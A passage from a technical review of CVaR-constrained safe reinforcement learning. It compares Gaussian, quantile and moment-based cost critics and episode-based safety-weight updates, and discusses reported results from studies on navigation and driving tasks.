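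The correction can grow quickly, because each training target builds on the next state's target. Suppose a critic drops the lowest tenth of its cost quantiles at every step. An accident with a 10% probability then appears to have a probability of 11.1% one step earlier and 29% ten steps earlier, and it appears certain 22 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found that truncating too many quantiles can suppress learning when rewards and costs are sparse, so they switched truncation off for the navigation tasks. In those tasks, they kept the pooled quantiles and used a CVaR estimate for both the actor and the safety weight.

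On five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q's mean cost converged below the limit in both training and testing. The bias in its cost estimates converged to zero, while other methods' estimates stayed too high or fluctuated. Early in training, however, COX-Q underestimated costs and exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

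COX-Q also shortens exploratory changes to an action when they would push the predicted mean cost above the budget. In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues compared it with a version of ORAC that used the same truncated critics, so that only the exploration differed. At an intersection without traffic lights, COX-Q had 1,123 collisions and road departures during training, and ORAC had 3,589. In 2,000 test drives, COX-Q collided 12 times and ORAC 18. In an overtaking task, the two collided about equally often, but ORAC ran out of time in 887 drives and COX-Q in none. Each result comes from a single training run.

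None of these comparisons includes a Gaussian critic. At the intersection, COX-Q had a collision or left the road in only 0.7% of test drives. For all-or-nothing accidents this rare, a Gaussian formula with the correct moments would overestimate CVaR at α = 0.1.

### Setting the safety weight from real episodes

Keswani and colleagues change how the algorithm adjusts the safety weight λ. Their method, Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic (SL-SAC), keeps a list of recent episode costs and updates

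λ ← max(0, λ + η (CVaR of the recent episodes − d)).

The actor still minimises λ times the critic's CVaR estimate. The name refers to the reward critics, which train with added random noise (Langevin dynamics) to find more varied solutions. The cost critic is an ordinary quantile critic, because the same noise made its training unstable.

Updating λ from the CVaR measured over recent episodes corrects the level of risk at which training settles. In the earlier example of an agent that chooses its speed, the Gaussian critic led to a speed of 0.40 instead of the safe 0.25. With enough recent episodes to measure the CVaR accurately, λ keeps rising until the true CVaR is 25. The agent then settles at 0.25 even with the Gaussian critic, and λ ends at 1.6, which compensates for the critic's low estimate. Because this update uses complete, undiscounted episodes, it also avoids the errors from averaging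 over states and from converting the budget.

Even with a correct λ, the choice between different kinds of risk depends on how the critic ranks them. In the earlier choice between an accident costing 39.9 in 10% of episodes and one costing 100 in 2%, the Gaussian formula rates the second as riskier, although only the first exceeds the budget. If both earn the same reward, the actor takes the first. The measured CVaR then stays above the budget and λ keeps rising, which strengthens the actor's preference for the first.

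Measuring CVaR from a small set of episodes also tends to underestimate it. With ten recent episodes, the measured CVaR in the speed example averages only 65% of the true value, and training would settle at a speed of 0.38, almost as fast as with the Gaussian critic's estimate. With 100 episodes, it would settle at 0.28. But 100 episodes of 1,000 steps take up a tenth of a million-step training run, so λ would reflect policies the agent has long since changed.

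Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC at α = 0.5 on ten tasks with a budget of 25. It had the lowest mean cost on seven, including a tie at zero. On Walker2d, its mean cost was 5.1, compared with 29.1 for the quantile version of WCSAC, which sets λ from the critic. On PointGoal1, WCSAC was more cautious, with a mean cost of 3.2 and a return of 5.5, compared with 16.9 and 11.0 for SL-SAC. Keswani and colleagues report only mean costs, so the results do not show whether the new update controls the tail better.

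### Keeping two or three moments

The simplest correction replaces the Gaussian multiplier with the largest one possible for any distribution, √((1 − α)/α). At α = 0.1, the multiplier rises from 1.755 to 3. If the mean and standard deviation are right, the estimate is never too low. It is exact for the 90/10 policy, and therefore for the speed example, where training would settle at the safe speed of 0.25.

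For other costs, it can be much too high. It overestimates the CVaR of an exponential cost by 21%, and for a cost of 100 in one episode in a hundred it gives 31 instead of 10. A second limit helps with rare accidents. Since CVaR never exceeds μ/α for non-negative costs, the critic can use the smaller of the two values:

CVaR estimate = min( μ + σ√((1 − α)/α), μ/α ).

This gives exactly 10 in the last example. In fact, μ/α is exact for any all-or-nothing accident with a probability of at most α.

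The guarantee fails if the learned standard deviation is too small. The biased Wasserstein loss can give the 90/10 policy a standard deviation of 9.95 instead of 30, and the cautious multiplier then yields a CVaR of 39.9 instead of the true 100. Learning the mean square of the cost-return with an ordinary squared error would avoid this bias, so the loss needs to be corrected before the multiplier does.

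An even simpler method is to limit only the mean cost. Keeping it at or below αd guarantees a CVaR of at most d for any non-negative cost. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, the limit on the mean is 2.5, which is stricter than necessary if every episode costs about the same. Tetteh and Fleming tried looser limits of 10 and 5 on two simulated robots. SAC-Lagrangian then kept its CVaR at α = 0.1 within 25 on both, with a return of 1,693 on HalfCheetah and 1,000 on Hopper. PPO-Lagrangian met the CVaR limit on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. They did one training run per setting.

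A skewness term is less cautious. The critic would learn the third moment of the cost-return in the same way as the mean square, by cubing C = c + γC′:

E[C³] = c³ + 3γc² E[C′] + 3γ²c E[C′²] + γ³ E[C′³].

The critic can compute the skewness from the three moments and then apply the correction derived earlier. For a cost of 100 in one episode in a hundred, the corrected estimate is 55, but the true value is 10. Applying the two limits above as well would lower the estimate to 10, so a skewness term is safer to use with them than alone.

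### Mixtures and extreme value models

A Gaussian mixture describes the cost-return as a weighted sum of several normal curves. In the example where a tenth of the layouts are hard, two curves are enough, one centred on a cost of 10 and the other on 200. The mixture's CVaR at α = 0.1 is then about 200, while a single normal curve gives 129. The mixture's CVaR takes slightly more work to compute, because the algorithm has to search for the cost at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins.

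A Gaussian mixture critic is harder to train than one that predicts a single Gaussian. If the critic uses two Gaussians for each possible successor state, the correct distribution for the present state has two Gaussians per successor, and the critic has to compress them all into two. This compression can remove a component with low probability but high cost.

Extreme value theory models only the tail. For many distributions, the costs above a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter ν is 0 for an exponential tail and larger for heavier tails. A critic can fit this distribution to the costs above the threshold and extrapolate to smaller α. For an exponential cost, a correct fit to the worst tenth of outcomes gives the exact CVaR at α = 0.01. But the fit can't reveal kinds of accident missing from the data, and an all-or-nothing cost has no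 smooth tail to extrapolate.

Keswani and colleagues assume a generalised Pareto tail in a proof rather than learning one from data. If the costs in the worst share α follow this distribution and the CVaR is within the budget, the probability of exceeding the budget is at most α(1 − ν)^(1/ν), where ν is the shape parameter. For an exponential tail, the bound is α/e, or 3.7% at α = 0.1. Without the assumption, a CVaR within the budget guarantees only that the probability is below 10%. The printed theorem uses the risk symbol for the confidence level, although the rest of the paper uses it for the worst share, so inserting 0.1 would give 33% instead of 3.7%.

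### Data, computation and direction of error

The Gaussian formula needs slightly less data than a direct average of the worst outcomes at α = 0.1, and much less at α = 0.01, where its systematic error is also larger. For independent samples of an exponential cost, suppose the standard error must be 5% of the estimated value. At α = 0.1, the Gaussian formula needs about 560 samples and a direct average of the worst tenth needs about 700. At α = 0.01, the Gaussian formula needs about 610 and a direct average of the worst hundredth needs about 2,500. Estimating the third moment alone to the same precision takes about 7,600 samples, so a skewness term saves computation but not data.

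A quantile critic needs more computation than a Gaussian one. With 32 predicted and 32 target quantiles, each stored step produces 1,024 prediction errors, and ORAC repeats this for five cost critics. Modern hardware handles these small calculations in parallel, so training time grows much less than the number of calculations.

| Option | Main demand | Direction of error at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
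| Gaussian formula | Little data or computation | Low for accidents with a probability near 10%, high for much rarer ones |
| Multiplier of 3, with the limit μ/α | Same as the Gaussian | High or exact, if the moments are right |
| Mean limit of αd | Least of all | High or exact, if the mean is right |
| Skewness term | Much more data | Either; unreliable for strong skewness |
| Fixed set of quantiles | More computation | Low for accidents rarer than the last quantile |
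| Implicit quantile network | More computation and tail data | Either, depending on the Huber threshold and noise |
| Gaussian mixture | Harder training | Low if a rare component disappears |
| Safety weight from recent episodes | Many complete episodes | Low if there are few episodes |

The table assumes that the learned quantities are otherwise accurate.

### When tail constraints fail anyway

Tetteh and Fleming tested four ways to tighten the constraint in navigation tasks with many hazards, at α = 0.1 and with a budget of 25:

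- A critic predicts whether the robot can avoid violations, and the policy maximises reward only where it can.
- The state includes the unspent part of the budget, and the agent receives a penalty once it has spent everything.
- The safety weight depends on the tail of the last ten training episodes, while the critic predicts only the mean.
- A critic with 32 quantiles supplies the actor's penalty, and the safety weight follows the measured CVaR of episodes.

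The last approach combines the two main corrections, a flexible tail model and a safety weight based on real costs, and it failed like the others. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming measured 17 policies, including one trained without a constraint, and none had a CVaR within the budget. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the versions with a tail-based safety weight or a quantile critic had almost no return and a CVaR between 200 and 420.

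Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. With OQ-SAC, all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes were within the budget, with typical returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. If hazards lie where the robot has to go, penalizing risk also discourages the robot from doing the task.

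This account fits the results but does not fully explain them. A robot that stands still outside the hazards has a return of about zero and no cost, so a policy with no return and a CVaR above 130 is worse than doing nothing. A conflict between reward and safety can't be the only cause of such a policy. Training must also have failed to find the safe policies that exist, perhaps because the robot gets stuck in hazards or because the critics are wrong there.

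The evidence also has limits that Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. The tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, so other differences between the two groups could explain the result. In the study of tighter constraints, none of the 38 training runs repeated a configuration on the same task.

They also trained OQ-SAC on PointGoal1 with different numbers of hazards to vary the difficulty within one task. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 7 and the CVaR reached 397. But the safety weight was fixed at 0.06 throughout. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within the budget, and those episodes had an average return of 28, so a higher weight might well have brought the tail within the budget too.

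Results from McCarthy and colleagues suggest that agents can meet a CVaR limit on PointGoal1. With the formula that uses b, both WCSAC and ORAC kept the CVaR at α = 0.5 below the budget of 10 and earned returns of about 34. McCarthy and colleagues used shorter episodes and a milder risk level than Tetteh and Fleming, and trained for five million steps, compared with one million in most of Tetteh and Fleming's runs. Nobody has yet reported the CVaR at α = 0.1 for those policies, but it can't exceed five times the CVaR at α = 0.5, which puts it below 45.
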